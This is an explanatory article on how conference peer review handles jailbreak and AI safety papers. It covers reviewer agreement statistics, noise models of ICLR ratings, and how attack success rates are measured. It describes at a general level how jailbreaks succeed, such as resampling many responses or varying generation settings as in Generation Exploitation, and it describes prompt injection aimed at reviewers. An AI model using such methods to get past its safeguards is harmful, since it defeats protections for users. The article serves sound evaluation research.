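# How well conference peer review screens AI safety and jailbreak research

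## How a conference reviews a jailbreak paper

Machine learning researchers publish mostly through conferences. The best known are NeurIPS (Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (International Conference on Learning Representations), each held once a year. Authors submit a finished paper by a deadline, other researchers read and score it, and the organisers accept roughly a quarter of submissions. Many readers then treat an accepted paper as an established result. Papers on the safety of language models, including those on how to make models misbehave and how to prevent it, go through the same process.

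ICML (2026) received 24,661 submissions to its main track and accepted 6,552, about 27%. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports 21,575 valid main-track submissions that year and 5,290 acceptances, or 24.5%. ICLR (2026) accepted 5,355 of 19,525 valid submissions, or 27.4%. Authors withdrew 5,042 submissions, and the acceptance rate among papers that stayed in until a decision was 39%.

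ICLR's 2027 round is about twice as large again. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026) reports 40,458 papers with public ratings by early November 2026 and 125,048 reviews, or about 3.1 per paper. At its working figure of three hours per review, the first round alone took about 188 working years. None of these totals is broken down by topic, so there is no official count of safety submissions, let alone jailbreak papers.

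### The terms, and an imaginary paper

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to comply with a request it was trained to refuse. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that a model reads, such as a web page or an email, and those instructions make the model act against its user's wishes. A defence is a change to a model, or to the system around it, that aims to stop jailbreaks or prompt injections. Prompt injection is also a problem for conferences, because a submission could contain hidden instructions that steer a reviewer's language model. ICML forbids this and runs software to detect it.

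Papers on attacks and defences usually rest on an attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful goals for which a judge counts the attack as successful. The judge may be a person, a simple rule or another language model. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write it as a function J that takes a harmful prompt P and the model's response R and returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. With one response to each of n prompts, the rate is then

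ASR = (1/n) × [J(R₁; P₁) + J(R₂; P₂) + … + J(Rₙ; Pₙ)].

Any such number should be based on a threat model, a statement of the attacker's goals, knowledge, permitted actions and resources. Chouldechova and colleagues observe that jailbreak studies often leave much of this unstated.

Suppose a submission presents a new jailbreak attack, tested on 100 harmful prompts with one target model and one automated judge. The new attack succeeds on 65% of the prompts and an older attack on 40%, so the authors conclude that theirs is better. The two percentages come from a hypothetical case in Chouldechova and colleagues. The sample size is realistic. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) found that the common sets of harmful prompts hold 100 to 500 items, and that some papers test on as few as 40.

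A good many choices sit behind the 65 and the 40. Most of those below come from these two papers:

- The prompts: which collection they come from, how the authors picked these 100, what kinds of harm and which languages they cover, and whether the authors also used them to develop the attack.
- The target model: which version, with what system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), what formatting around the user's message, what limit on response length, what numerical precision, and what temperature (the setting for how much randomness goes into each response).
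- The attacker's position: whether the attacker can see the model's internal weights or only chat with it, and whether the authors developed the attack on the target itself or on another model.
- The budget: how many queries and how much computation each attack may use on a prompt.
- The older attack: whose code the authors ran, how much effort they put into tuning it, or whether they copied the 40% from an earlier paper.
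- The counting: how many responses the authors drew for each prompt, which of them went to the judge, and whether a single success among several was enough.
- The judge: what it is, what instructions it had, and where it drew the line between success and failure.

The review depends on how many of the choices behind a paper's reported success rates the reviewer can see, and how many they are expected to check. Whether two such rates are enough to call one method "better" than another is a separate question.

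### From submission to decision

In its main-track handbook, NeurIPS (2026) allows nine pages for the main text, with further pages for references and technical appendices, and requires a checklist on matters such as reproducibility. Authors may add a file of up to 100 megabytes with code and data, and are encouraged but not required to upload code. Everything must be anonymous, because reviewers and authors are not supposed to learn each other's names. A rule particularly relevant to jailbreak papers is that authors who expose a security vulnerability should follow the disclosure procedures of the system's owner.

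Reviewers then bid on the submissions they would like to read. A matching process uses these bids to assign papers and avoids giving a paper to its authors' colleagues or recent co-authors. A reviewer who feels unqualified for a paper is supposed to tell its area chair, the senior reviewer who reads the reviews and recommends acceptance or rejection. In 2026 NeurIPS tried to give each area chair papers from a single subject area. These steps make it likely that the reviewers know something about language models, but it's still possible that none of them has measured an attack success rate.

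Three or four people review the paper. ICML requires at least three reviews for each submission. For ICLR 2026, 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews, an average of just over four per reviewer. NeurIPS reviewers had from 29 May to 25 June to do their reviews. On the NeurIPS form, each reviewer summarises the paper, lists its strengths and weaknesses, asks the authors a few questions, and rates the paper from 1 to 4 on quality, clarity, significance and originality. The reviewer also gives an overall score from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept), with 3 and 4 as borderline grades, and rates their own confidence from 1 to 5. The ICML form is nearly the same but uses "soundness" instead of "quality".

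Suppose the imaginary paper gets scores of 5, 4 and 3. The first reviewer likes the 25-point margin, the second wants tests on another target model, and the third asks how often the automated judge agrees with people. Any of them could also flag the paper for an ethics review. Ethics reviewers can comment on a paper but cannot reject it. The program chairs, who run the selection process, can reject it in extreme cases.

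Before the authors reply, the area chair writes a first assessment, which NeurIPS's *Refining the Review Cycle* (2026) introduced as a pilot. In it, the chair tells them whether the paper is heading for rejection, is one of the few certain acceptances, or depends on their answers to a short list of questions. A paper with scores of 5, 4 and 3 will probably get the questions.

The rules for the authors' reply, or rebuttal, differ by conference. At NeurIPS, authors have up to 10,000 characters to answer each review. They may report new results, but they cannot revise the paper or upload files, and the decision is still based on the original submission. ICML allows a rebuttal, a follow-up from the reviewer and a follow-up from the authors, each up to 5,000 characters. ICLR lets authors revise the paper during the discussion and lets reviewers ask for extra experiments of limited scope. If the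 authors in our example run both attacks on a second model, they can add the experiment and its method to the paper at ICLR. At NeurIPS, they can report the two new percentages only in their reply.

The reviewers and the area chair then discuss the paper without the authors. NeurIPS tells area chairs to look beyond the scores to the comments, and to "take a decisive stand on borderline papers". An area chair who wants to overrule unanimous reviewers has to write a justification as thorough as a full review. This requirement doesn't apply when the reviewers are split, and much of the decision then depends on the area chair's judgement. The area chair goes through the decisions with a senior area chair, who discusses them with the program chairs before the authors hear the result. At ICML in 2026, the whole process took about three months, from the deadline on 28 January to notification on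 30 April.

ICLR 2026 shows how much area chairs may have to judge for themselves. Midway through the discussion period, someone exploited a flaw in OpenReview, the website these conferences use for reviewing, and released the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs for a large share of the submissions. Reports of threats and attempted collusion followed. The organisers restored all scores to what they had been before the rebuttals, froze the discussion and gave every paper a new area chair, who had to infer how the discussion would have ended. Acceptances tracked the reviewers' opinions much as in earlier years, and ICLR took this as a sign that the remedy had worked. It could also mean that the missing discussion would not have changed many decisions.

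### What reviewers do not have to check

None of the three conferences lists running the code among a reviewer's duties. NeurIPS mentions it only as an option, saying that anyone "planning to run any submitted code" should do so in a secure environment because nobody has vetted the files. ICML lists bidding, checking assignments, reviewing for correctness and merit, following the policy on language models, reading the authors' responses and joining the discussion. ICLR's step-by-step instructions for reviewers, from reading the paper to making the final recommendation, don't include running code.

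Reviewers at NeurIPS and ICLR need not read the supplementary material, although ICLR suggests checking it before asking the authors a question. This leaves a gap in the review of jailbreak papers, because the harmful prompts, the judge's exact instructions and the target model's raw responses seldom fit into nine pages. They tend to end up in the supplementary material, if the authors provide them at all.

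Reviewers do have to examine the argument. ICML asks them to consider whether the experiments test the hypotheses and "whether empirical claims do indeed follow from empirical results". A good reviewer of the imaginary paper can therefore object that one target model is too few, or that the text never describes the judge. But in this kind of checking, the reviewer accepts the 65 and the 40 in the results table as given. The confidence scale, which NeurIPS and ICML word almost identically, allows an even lighter reading. A reviewer who chooses 3 out of 5 is "fairly confident", and the definition of that grade includes "Math/other details were not carefully checked". Only the top grade means that the reviewer checked the details carefully.

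Conferences probably couldn't ask for much more from volunteers, who have three hours for a review. Beyer and colleagues report that GCG, a widely used automated attack, needs 256,000 forward passes (runs of an input through the model) for each harmful prompt at its default settings. If the older attack in the imaginary paper were GCG, re-running it on all 100 prompts would take 25.6 million forward passes, not counting any needed to test the new attack.

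Reviewers may also leave the choice of the older attack unquestioned. ICLR does not require authors to compare their work with preprints (papers posted online without review) or with anything published in the two months before the deadline. NeurIPS treats preprints and published papers alike, but in 2026 it counted anything that appeared online after 1 March as contemporaneous, and it does not reject a submission for comparing badly with contemporaneous work. These rules are fair to authors, who cannot keep up with everything, but a paper can follow them and show only that its attack beats an older one, even when much better attacks are already known.

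### Three things "screening" can mean

When the chairs of ICLR announced their submission policies for 2027, they wrote that the most important function of review is to help researchers separate signal from noise. They think it should also improve the work, give findings credibility with non-experts who must act on them, and help institutions decide where jobs and money go. They judge a paper on two axes, correctness and significance. They wrote that correctness is mostly objective, though verifying it can take a huge amount of work, while significance is a matter of a community's taste.

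Screening safety papers can mean ranking them by merit, so that the most valuable ones are accepted. It can also mean rejecting unsound claims, however interesting they would be if true, or making enough of the methods, data and criticism public that an outsider can later find and correct a mistake. The overall score on the review form combines value and soundness. At NeurIPS, for example, a 5 means a paper is technically solid and has high potential value.

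A process can do one of these jobs well and another badly. Suppose the automated judge in the imaginary paper counted 20 harmless responses as successes, so the new attack really worked on only 45 of the 100 prompts. Reviewers who all read the reported 65% could agree perfectly about the paper's merit and all be wrong. Adding reviewers or refining the scale would not help, because the error is in the automated judge's labels. An auditor who re-judged all 100 responses would catch the error but still have no view on whether a sound jailbreak paper deserves a place at the conference more than a sound robotics paper.

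Conferences can systematically reject bad claims that are easy to check. For its 2026 round, ICLR used software to check the references in submissions against bibliographic databases and a web search. Area chairs and then program chairs reviewed whatever the software flagged, and they rejected every paper confirmed to cite works that do not exist. Attack success rates can't be checked against a database, so somebody has to run the attack again or at least read the model's responses.

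A rejected paper can stay in circulation, since NeurIPS lets authors post a preprint under their own names before and during review. NeurIPS publishes the reviews of accepted papers, but those of a rejected paper only if its authors agree. If a reviewer spots the judge's 20 mistakes, NeurIPS rejects the paper and its authors keep the reviews private, readers can still find the preprint and its 65% but not the reviewer's objection. Once review is over, ICLR makes every paper public, including rejected ones, along with its authors' names and its reviews. The same objection would then appear next to the paper, where anyone about to cite the 65% could find it.

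## How often reviewers agree, and what an acceptance shows

A conference normally reviews each paper once, so nobody finds out what other reviewers would have decided. In 2014 and 2021, the NeurIPS program chairs sent about a tenth of the submissions to two committees that worked separately. Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, treats these experiments as the field's only direct measurements of how much a decision depends on who reviews the paper.

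### The same papers, judged twice

In 2014 NeurIPS received 1,678 submissions, and the program chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, picked 170 of them for double review. They divided the reviewers into two groups at random, split the area chairs by hand so that both groups had enough expertise, and asked authors to answer each set of reviews separately. Four papers dropped out along the way. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, give the outcome for the other 166:

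| | Committee 1 accepted | Committee 1 rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Committee 2 accepted | 22 | 22 |
| Committee 2 rejected | 21 | 101 |

The two committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers (25.9%). Most of their agreement was on rejections, and two committees that each reject three-quarters of their papers will often reject the same ones. They agreed less on which papers to accept. Committee 2 accepted only 22 (51%) of the 43 papers that Committee 1 accepted, and those 22 were half of the 44 that Committee 2 accepted in total. With different reviewers, about half of the papers at the conference would have been different ones.

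Suppose each committee had accepted a quarter of the papers at random. Both would accept a given paper with probability 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16, and both would reject it with probability 3/4 × 3/4 = 9/16. They would disagree on the remaining 6/16, or 37.5%, which is about 62 papers, compared with the actual 43. A rerun would replace three-quarters of the accepted papers, instead of half. The committees therefore clearly did better than chance, but the size of the improvement is uncertain because each accepted so few papers. Cortes and Lawrence estimate that a rerun would keep between 38% and 64% of accepted papers.

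The 2021 experiment was about five times as large. In *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report on 882 papers that were still under review when the first reviews came out. This time neither reviewers nor area chairs knew which papers had a second committee. The committees disagreed on 203 papers (23.0%). They accepted 22.7% of papers on average, so accepting papers at random at that rate would have produced disagreement on 2 × 0.227 × 0.773 = 35.1%. The two committees made 401 acceptances in total, and in 203 of these (50.6%) the other committee rejected the paper. The conference had grown more than fivefold since 2014, but Beygelzimer and colleagues found no sign that its decisions had become noisier.

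The 23.0% figure slightly understates disagreement because it counts the 118 papers, out of 882, that authors withdrew after seeing the reviews as cases of agreement. Huang leaves them out and gets 203 splits among 764 papers, or 26.6%. On the other hand, some authors worked harder on their replies to the committee that seemed more favourable, and in 50 cases they replied only to the committee with the higher scores. This probably made the committees look somewhat less consistent than they would be in ordinary review.

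An acceptance is some evidence of what other reviewers would think. In 2021, a paper had about a 49% chance of being accepted by one committee if the other had accepted it, and about a 15% chance if the other had rejected it.

After the decisions, the chairs showed area chairs the other committee's reviews of papers on which the two committees had disagreed, and got feedback on 99 of the 203 papers. In 48% of the answers, the area chair called the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. In 45% the area chair stood by their own committee's decision, and in only 7% did they think the other committee had been right. But in some cases one committee had found a serious problem that the other had missed, such as an incorrect proof, a flaw in the method or very similar earlier work. The chairs rejected four papers that one committee had accepted, because they considered a flaw in each to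 be fatal. In two more cases the committees could not agree whether a flaw was fatal.

These cases are the most relevant to jailbreak papers, where a badly chosen judge or a poorly tuned older attack is a flaw in the method. In another 2021 result that probably matters for these papers, one set of committees flagged 23 papers for ethics review and the other flagged 22, but only 3 papers were on both lists. Whether a paper on attacking language models gets an ethics review may depend mostly on who reads it.

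### Poor papers are easier to identify than good ones

Cortes and Lawrence also looked into where the disagreement comes from. They had about 6,000 scores, and they modelled the score that reviewer j gave to paper i as a sum of three parts:

score = fᵢ + bⱼ + eᵢⱼ

Here f is the part of the score that all reviewers of the paper share, b is how generous or harsh the reviewer is in general, and e is the reviewer's individual opinion of the paper. The variances were 1.28 for f, 0.24 for b and 1.27 for e. After correcting for harsh and generous reviewers, the shared part makes up 1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27), or about half, of the variation in scores, and individual opinion makes up the rest. When Cortes and Lawrence simulated a conference with three such reviewers per paper, a second run accepted about 63% of the papers accepted in the first, so differences of opinion could account for much of what they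 had seen.

They then compared the scores with the papers' citation counts seven years later. Among the 414 accepted papers, average score had no detectable correlation with citations (0.05, with a standard error of 0.05). They were able to trace 680 of the 1,264 rejected papers, and among those the correlation was 0.22. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. They concluded that the review process was good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

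The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because accepted papers nearly all have high scores, and a correlation shrinks when one of the two quantities hardly varies. Citations also measure influence rather than soundness, so a jailbreak paper with an inflated success rate could collect hundreds of citations from later papers that use its attack as a comparison. But the 2021 experiment supports the same conclusion. The two committees chose 29 and 25 papers for talks and "spotlights", the conference's marks of distinction, and agreed on only 3. They disagreed on accept-or-reject decisions about a third less often than they would have by chance, but the improvement over chance was only 8% for these top papers.

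### A model of five years of ICLR

ICLR publishes its reviewers' ratings, so researchers can estimate how consistent its reviews are without a second committee. Arbuzov and colleagues did this for 2023 to 2027. They used first-round ratings, which reviewers give before the discussion can pull them together. Their model works as follows:

1. Each paper has a quality s. The variance of s across papers sets the unit of measurement, so it equals 1.
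2. Each reviewer forms an impression of the paper, x = s + e, where e is a random error with variance v. Errors are independent between reviewers.
3. The reviewer turns this impression into one of the ratings on the form, for example a 5 or a 6.
4. The researchers look for the value of v, and the cut-offs between ratings, that make the actual ratings most likely.

The review noise, v, compares how much the reviews of one paper differ with how much papers differ from one another. Two reviewers' impressions of the same paper have a correlation of 1/(1 + v). This correlation was 0.27 in 2023, when v was 2.73, and 0.19 in 2027, when v was 4.21. Averaging the reviews of three reviewers reduces the noise to v/3, because their errors partly cancel out. The averages of two such panels in 2027 would have a correlation of 0.42.

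Reviewers disagreed about as much in 2025 as in 2023, so the ratings don't support the idea that overwork had made them careless. The rating scale stayed the same over this period, and the variance among reviews of one paper fell slightly, from 2.27 to 2.05. The variance between papers fell much more, from 0.73 to 0.49, which made papers harder to tell apart. Ratings of 8, which mean a clear accept, dropped from 12.0% to 7.8% of the total, and more papers ended up close to the threshold. Arbuzov and colleagues don't know whether the submissions had become more alike or reviewers had become reluctant to give top ratings.

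To see how this affects which papers are accepted, they simulated a conference for each year. The simulation draws papers and ratings from the fitted model, accepts the 32% with the highest average rating, breaking ties at random, and then reviews the same papers again with new reviewers. The first two columns of figures below come from real ratings, and the last two come from the simulation.

| Year | Papers with ratings (counted) | Correlation of two impressions (estimated) | Accepted papers that a rerun accepts again (simulated) | Top-tenth papers rejected (simulated) |
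|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4,833 | 0.27 | 56.4% | 13% |
| 2024 | 6,954 | 0.23 | 54.3% | 15% |
| 2025 | 11,423 | 0.22 | 53.6% | 16% |
| 2026 | 18,791 | 0.20 | 52.4% | 17% |
| 2027 | 40,458 | 0.19 | 47.0% | 25% |

Allowing for chance, the 47% for 2027 is a worse result than the similar 49% that NeurIPS observed in 2021. The simulated conference accepts a larger share of papers, so accepting papers at random would reproduce 32% of its accepted list, compared with 23% at NeurIPS.

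Two changes in procedure explain most of the sudden drop in 2027. ICLR replaced its six-level scale with four levels, and papers had about three reviews instead of about four. In the simulation, the share of accepted papers that really belong in the top 32% fell by 5.4 percentage points, from 63.9% to 58.5%, and the increase in noise explains only 0.7 points of that. With three reviews on four levels, many papers get exactly the same average. In the simulation, 21% of all papers average 2.33, for instance from two 2s and a 3, which is exactly the acceptance threshold. Going back to 3.9 reviews per paper would recover 2.3 points but add about fifty working years of reviewing. Arbuzov and colleagues would prefer a staged review process.

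### Why rebuttal can raise agreement without improving selection

Ratings move closer together after the first round. In 2025, reviewers of ICLR papers that reached a decision raised 30% of their ratings and lowered 1.5%. They raised about half of the ratings that were more than 2.5 points below the paper's other reviews. As a result, the correlation between two ratings of the same paper rose from 0.15 to 0.33. The reviewers may have learned something about the papers.

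Reviewers who agree might also have just adjusted to each other's ratings. Suppose paper A gets ratings of 6, 6 and 3, an average of 5, and paper B gets 6, 5 and 5, an average of 5.33. Paper A's third reviewer sees that the others liked it and raises the 3 to a 6. Now all three agree, and paper A is ahead with an average of 6. But nobody has learned anything new about either paper, and the conference has lost the low rating, which was evidence that something was wrong with paper A.

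Arbuzov and colleagues tested how much this could matter by replaying the rating changes in simulation. Each simulated rating changed as real ratings had when they started at the same value and a similar distance from the other reviews, so the changes could not add any information about the papers. For 2025, the simulated correlation rose from 0.15 to 0.26, more than half of the real increase, but the share of selected papers that belonged in the top 32% fell from 61.3% to 57.7%. About a third of the newly selected papers belonged in the top 32%, compared with half of the papers they replaced.

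This shows that agreement can rise while selection gets worse, but not that this happens at ICLR. Real rebuttals contain arguments and sometimes data. Arbuzov and colleagues cite a finding by Louis and colleagues that reviewers raised 27.0% of ratings when the authors had replied to the review and 2.7% when they had not. The imaginary jailbreak paper had scores of 5, 4 and 3, and the reviewer who gave it a 3 wanted to know how often the automated judge agrees with people. If the authors have people label all 100 responses and report the result, that reviewer has a good reason to go up to 4. The public ratings would show the same change if the reviewer went up to 4 because the others seemed happy.

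The best evidence on real discussions comes from NeurIPS 2021, where two committees discussed the same papers separately. The correlation between their average scores barely rose, from 0.575 before discussion to 0.586 after it. If discussion brought reviewers closer to some common truth about a paper, the two committees should have moved closer to each other than that. Authors put uneven effort into their two replies, which may have hidden some improvement, though probably not a large one.

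### How far to trust the model

Huang's study applies a very similar model to ICLR's final scores from 2017 to 2025 and finds no significant trend in the noise. Arbuzov and colleagues also find that the noise in final ratings stayed flat. The increase they report appears only in first-round ratings. Whether reviewing has become noisier therefore depends largely on which set of ratings better predicts what a separate committee would do.

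On this point, Huang's results favour the first round. Huang used the final scores of ICLR 2021 to simulate two committees of four reviewers each, and they disagreed on 21.9% of papers. The real committees at NeurIPS disagreed on 26.6%, which would require a correlation between two impressions of 0.13 to 0.28. All five yearly estimates by Arbuzov and colleagues are in this range, but Huang's estimate from the 2021 final scores is 0.38. However, the comparison is between different conferences, and the gap in disagreement has other possible explanations. With three reviewers per committee instead of four, it is small enough to be due to chance. It also nearly disappears if area chairs sometimes decide differently on the same scores.

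Withdrawals could create a false trend toward noisier reviews. Authors often withdraw low-scoring papers, and if researchers leave those papers out, the remaining ones look more alike and the reviews look noisier. Huang demonstrated this with artificial data, in which the correlation seemed to fall steadily although its true value never changed. Arbuzov and colleagues kept withdrawn papers that had ratings, except in 2027, when their main source didn't include them. Adding 190 such papers from another archive lowers the noise for 2027 from 4.21 to 4.14, still above 2026's 3.91.

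The timing of the ratings is a smaller worry. After reviewers' names leaked, ICLR reset the 2026 scores to the beginning of the discussion period, so they are close to first-round ratings. The 2027 ratings date from early in the discussion. Since discussion tends to reduce measured noise, first-round noise in 2027 may have been even higher than the reported figure, but Arbuzov and colleagues could not measure this.

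The least realistic assumption is that the conference breaks ties at random. When Huang converted ICLR's ten-level scores from 2021 to four levels, 47.2% of papers tied at the threshold in committees of two. If each committee broke its ties by drawing lots, disagreement rose by about 7 points. If both used the same fixed rule, the change ranged from a fall of 5.3 points to a rise of 3.7. Real area chairs read the reviews and may notice things that a score of 2 or 3 doesn't capture, although they also add some arbitrariness. In 2025, they accepted only 75% of the papers that had been ahead after the first round.

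The fall in correlation from 0.27 to 0.19 therefore has better support than the 47%. It is based on actual ratings and remains after the checks on withdrawals. The 47% is calculated as if ICLR decided by first-round averages alone, which it does not, and ICLR has not yet made its actual decisions for 2027.

### The same score in different research areas

ICLR papers with similar average review scores have been accepted at very different rates across topics. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review*, sorted 50,289 ICLR papers from 2021 to 2026 into topics by their titles and abstracts, then compared acceptance rates among papers with nearly the same average score. At a score of about 5.0, acceptance rates averaged 52.6% in the five most successful topics and 6.6% in the five least successful.

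This eightfold difference is the most extreme one they found, as they acknowledge. It also combines six years in which the score needed for acceptance changed, which favors topics that were popular in lenient years. In 2026 alone, the median gap between two topics at a score of about 5.0 was 6.2 percentage points. Even that gap could be largely chance. If two topics each had 50 papers at this score and a true acceptance rate of 30%, their observed rates would typically differ by about 6 points.

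A test of all topics together is more convincing. Xu and colleagues predicted each paper's acceptance from its score and year, and found that adding its topics improved the prediction by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.028). Differences in reviewer confidence, review length and reviewer disagreement did not account for the effect. The difference between topics seems real, though it is probably modest for most of them. It may also be fair, since reviewers in one area may be stricter and area chairs may allow for that. Xu and colleagues want conferences to publish acceptance rates by area and score, and research communities to write their own review criteria.

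Their text and tables, including the appendices, contain no figure for jailbreaks, safety or robustness. The nearest topic is the use of language models as judges, where ICLR accepted 29.1% of 230 papers in 2026, close to the overall rate of 28.5%. Papers labeled "Societal/Fairness" did unusually badly in 2024, but ICLR used that label for only one year and its meaning was unclear. Neither result is a good guide to how jailbreak papers fare.

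These studies also don't report separately how often two committees agreed on safety papers. Both NeurIPS experiments predate ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so they can have included few, if any, papers on jailbreaking chatbots. But they drew papers at random from the whole conference, so a reasonable starting guess is that perhaps half of the accepted jailbreak papers would be rejected if the review were rerun. The true share could be lower, because reviewers can compare concrete success rates, or higher, because researchers have not settled what counts as a realistic attacker or a fair test.

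An experiment on how often reviewers agree about safety papers would have to be fairly large. Suppose one in twenty of the 21,575 submissions to NeurIPS 2025 was about safety, and the chairs sent a tenth of those to a second committee. That would be about 108 papers, of which each committee would accept about 26. If the second committee rejected half of the papers the first accepted, the standard error would be about 10 percentage points, and the result would be compatible with a true rate from 30% to 70%. To halve the error, the chairs would need to send about 400 safety papers to both committees.

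### Agreement is not correctness

Even perfect agreement in such an experiment would not show that the accepted papers are right. Arbuzov and colleagues define a paper's quality as whatever its reviewers have in common, which includes their shared mistakes. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of two committees that both choose papers by the number of references, and so would agree completely while making worthless decisions.

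If every paper has a correct decision, one committee must be wrong whenever two committees disagree. The committees disagreed on 203 papers in 2021, so at least 203 of their 1,764 decisions (11.5%) were wrong. The experiment sets no useful upper limit, because both committees may have been wrong about papers on which they agreed. The assumption that every paper has a correct decision is also doubtful for many papers, because two committees can reasonably differ about a paper's significance.

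Review committees can agree more often while catching fewer mistakes. Suppose a jailbreak paper has a serious flaw, each reviewer has a 20% chance of noticing it, and a committee of three rejects the paper if anyone does. A committee misses the flaw with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, and two committees reach the same decision half of the time. If reviewers are more rushed and each has only a 5% chance of noticing the flaw, a committee misses it 86% of the time. Two committees then agree in 76% of cases, nearly always because both have accepted the flawed paper.

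Lawrence concludes in *A Retrospective on the 2014 NeurIPS Experiment* that "inconsistent errors are better than consistent errors". If reviewers make different mistakes, a sound paper that one conference wrongly rejects has a fair chance at the next, and another committee may still catch a flaw that the first overlooked. But every committee would miss an error like the 20 miscounted responses in the imaginary paper if it saw only the reported 65%.

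## When two attack success rates can be compared

A results table doesn't show a judge's mistakes, but a close reader of the paper can find some other faults. One is comparing two success rates that measure different things, even if both are correct. If the 65% and the 40% in the imaginary paper measure different things, they give no grounds for calling its attack better.

### What a success rate estimates

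Chouldechova and colleagues compare the two percentages with the results of a clinical trial. Suppose 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, compared with 40% on the standard one. The numbers are indisputable as a description of these patients. The claim that the new treatment keeps more people alive also covers future patients, whose survival rates are unknown and can only be estimated from the trial. The claim that the treatment is superior is broader still, because side effects and cost may matter too. Nobody would accept the trial, however many patients it had, if the researchers had counted survivors after two years in one group and after three in the other.

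An ASR is also an estimate. It estimates the probability that an attack succeeds on a harmful goal, and three things fix that probability:

- The success criterion defines which responses count as undesirable. The judge in the experiment only approximates it.
- The distribution of goals is the population of harmful requests that the test prompts represent.
- The conditions cover what the attacker knows, may do and may spend, and how many responses count toward one goal.

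Two attack success rates (ASRs) support a conclusion about which attack is better, or which model is safer, if the underlying probabilities are worth comparing and each ASR validly measures its own probability. Validity requires more than accurate counting. Researchers could define an undesirable response as one that contains the word "hibiscus" and count such responses perfectly, but their ASR would have nothing to do with safety.

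The two procedures need not be identical. A test in English and a test in French need different prompts and perhaps different judges, but they can share a definition of success. Even the same procedure can measure different things when it is applied to different sets of prompts. Some studies report ASRs by type of harm and conclude that a model is weaker on one type than another. Chouldechova and colleagues object that nobody has calibrated the difficulty of the prompts, so those for one type may be harder than those for the other.

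*AI Red Teaming Through the Lens of Measurement Theory* (Chouldechova et al., 2024), an earlier workshop version, took the stricter position that ASRs "generally should not be compared across time, settings, or systems". The later version, which NeurIPS published in its position paper track, gives conditions under which they can be compared. Those conditions are more useful to a reviewer, who can ask the authors for any that are missing.

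Research on fooling image classifiers had standard conditions, in which success meant a wrong label and the attacker could change each pixel by only a small fixed amount. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that jailbreak research has no formal definition of a harmful response and no natural limit on the attacker. Developers also update commercial models without announcing it, so a 40% success rate copied from an earlier paper may describe a model that no longer exists. Each paper therefore has to set its own conditions, and its comparison of two attacks depends on whether it applied those conditions to both.

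### One response or many

The condition that authors most easily change without noticing is the number of tries. Suppose a model complies with a certain request with probability p each time, regardless of what it did before. It fails to comply K times in a row with probability (1 − p)^K, so the probability of at least one success in K tries is

1 − (1 − p)^K.

If a single response succeeds with probability p = 0.01, the probability that all 392 responses fail is 0.99^392, or about 2%. Sampling 392 responses instead of one therefore raises the attacker's success rate from 1% to about 98% without improving the attack.

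An attack success rate (ASR) computed from a single response per goal is a one-shot rate. A best-of-K rate counts a goal as met if any of K responses succeeds. Papers use "attack success rate" for both, and more specific terms are just as ambiguous. For example, "Top-1" in some papers means that at least one of several tries succeeded, and in others it means the success rate of the single best wording.

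The one-shot rate doesn't determine the best-of-K rate, because an attack's chance of success can vary from goal to goal. Imagine two attacks, each with a one-shot rate of 20% on 100 goals. One always succeeds on the same 20 goals and never on the other 80, so its best-of-49 rate is still 20%. The other has a 20% chance of success on each attempt at every goal, so its best-of-49 rate is 1 − 0.8^49, or more than 99.99%.

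Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turned this into a way of predicting best-of-K rates. They assume that success chances vary across goals according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves with two parameters, α and β. For large K this gives

best-of-K rate ≈ 1 − c × K^(−α), where c = Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)

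and Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to non-integers. When α is small, many goals have a success chance close to zero and the rate climbs slowly. From 100 tries per goal, they predicted best-of-1,000 rates with an average error of under 2 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simple baseline. Authors could use such a method to report two attacks at the same K without paying for every try. It does assume that the tries on a goal are independent. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in safety evaluation, warns that near-duplicate tries, varied tries and tries that adapt to earlier ones produce different curves.

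Results for Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, show that real attacks can succeed much less often than the simple formula predicts. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong prompt injections succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every attempt on every goal had a 4.7% chance, the rate would be 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100. The measured rates were lower, probably because some goals were much harder than others. Anthropic could truthfully have reported any of the three measured rates as the model's ASR.

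### The comparison of 89% with 31%

Chouldechova and colleagues take their main example from *Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-Source LLMs via Exploiting Generation* (2023) by Yangsibo Huang, Samyak Gupta and colleagues, which ICLR accepted. Its method, Generation Exploitation, leaves the harmful request unchanged and varies the model's text generation settings, such as the temperature. On Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from Meta, the paper reports an attack success rate of 89%, compared with 31% for GCG, and concludes that the new method is more effective.

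The two rates come from different counts:

1. For Generation Exploitation, Huang, Gupta and colleagues used 49 settings and drew 8 responses with each, or 392 responses per prompt. A scoring model picked the most promising response, and a classifier judged that one.
2. For GCG, they ran 500 optimisation steps per prompt, generated one response to the final result with fixed settings, and had the classifier judge it.

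The 89% is therefore close to a best-of-392 rate, while the 31% is a one-shot rate. The scoring model could miss a success, but Chouldechova and colleagues found that this lowers the best-of-392 rate only modestly. They suggest it would have been fairer to judge responses to 392 of GCG's 500 intermediate results.

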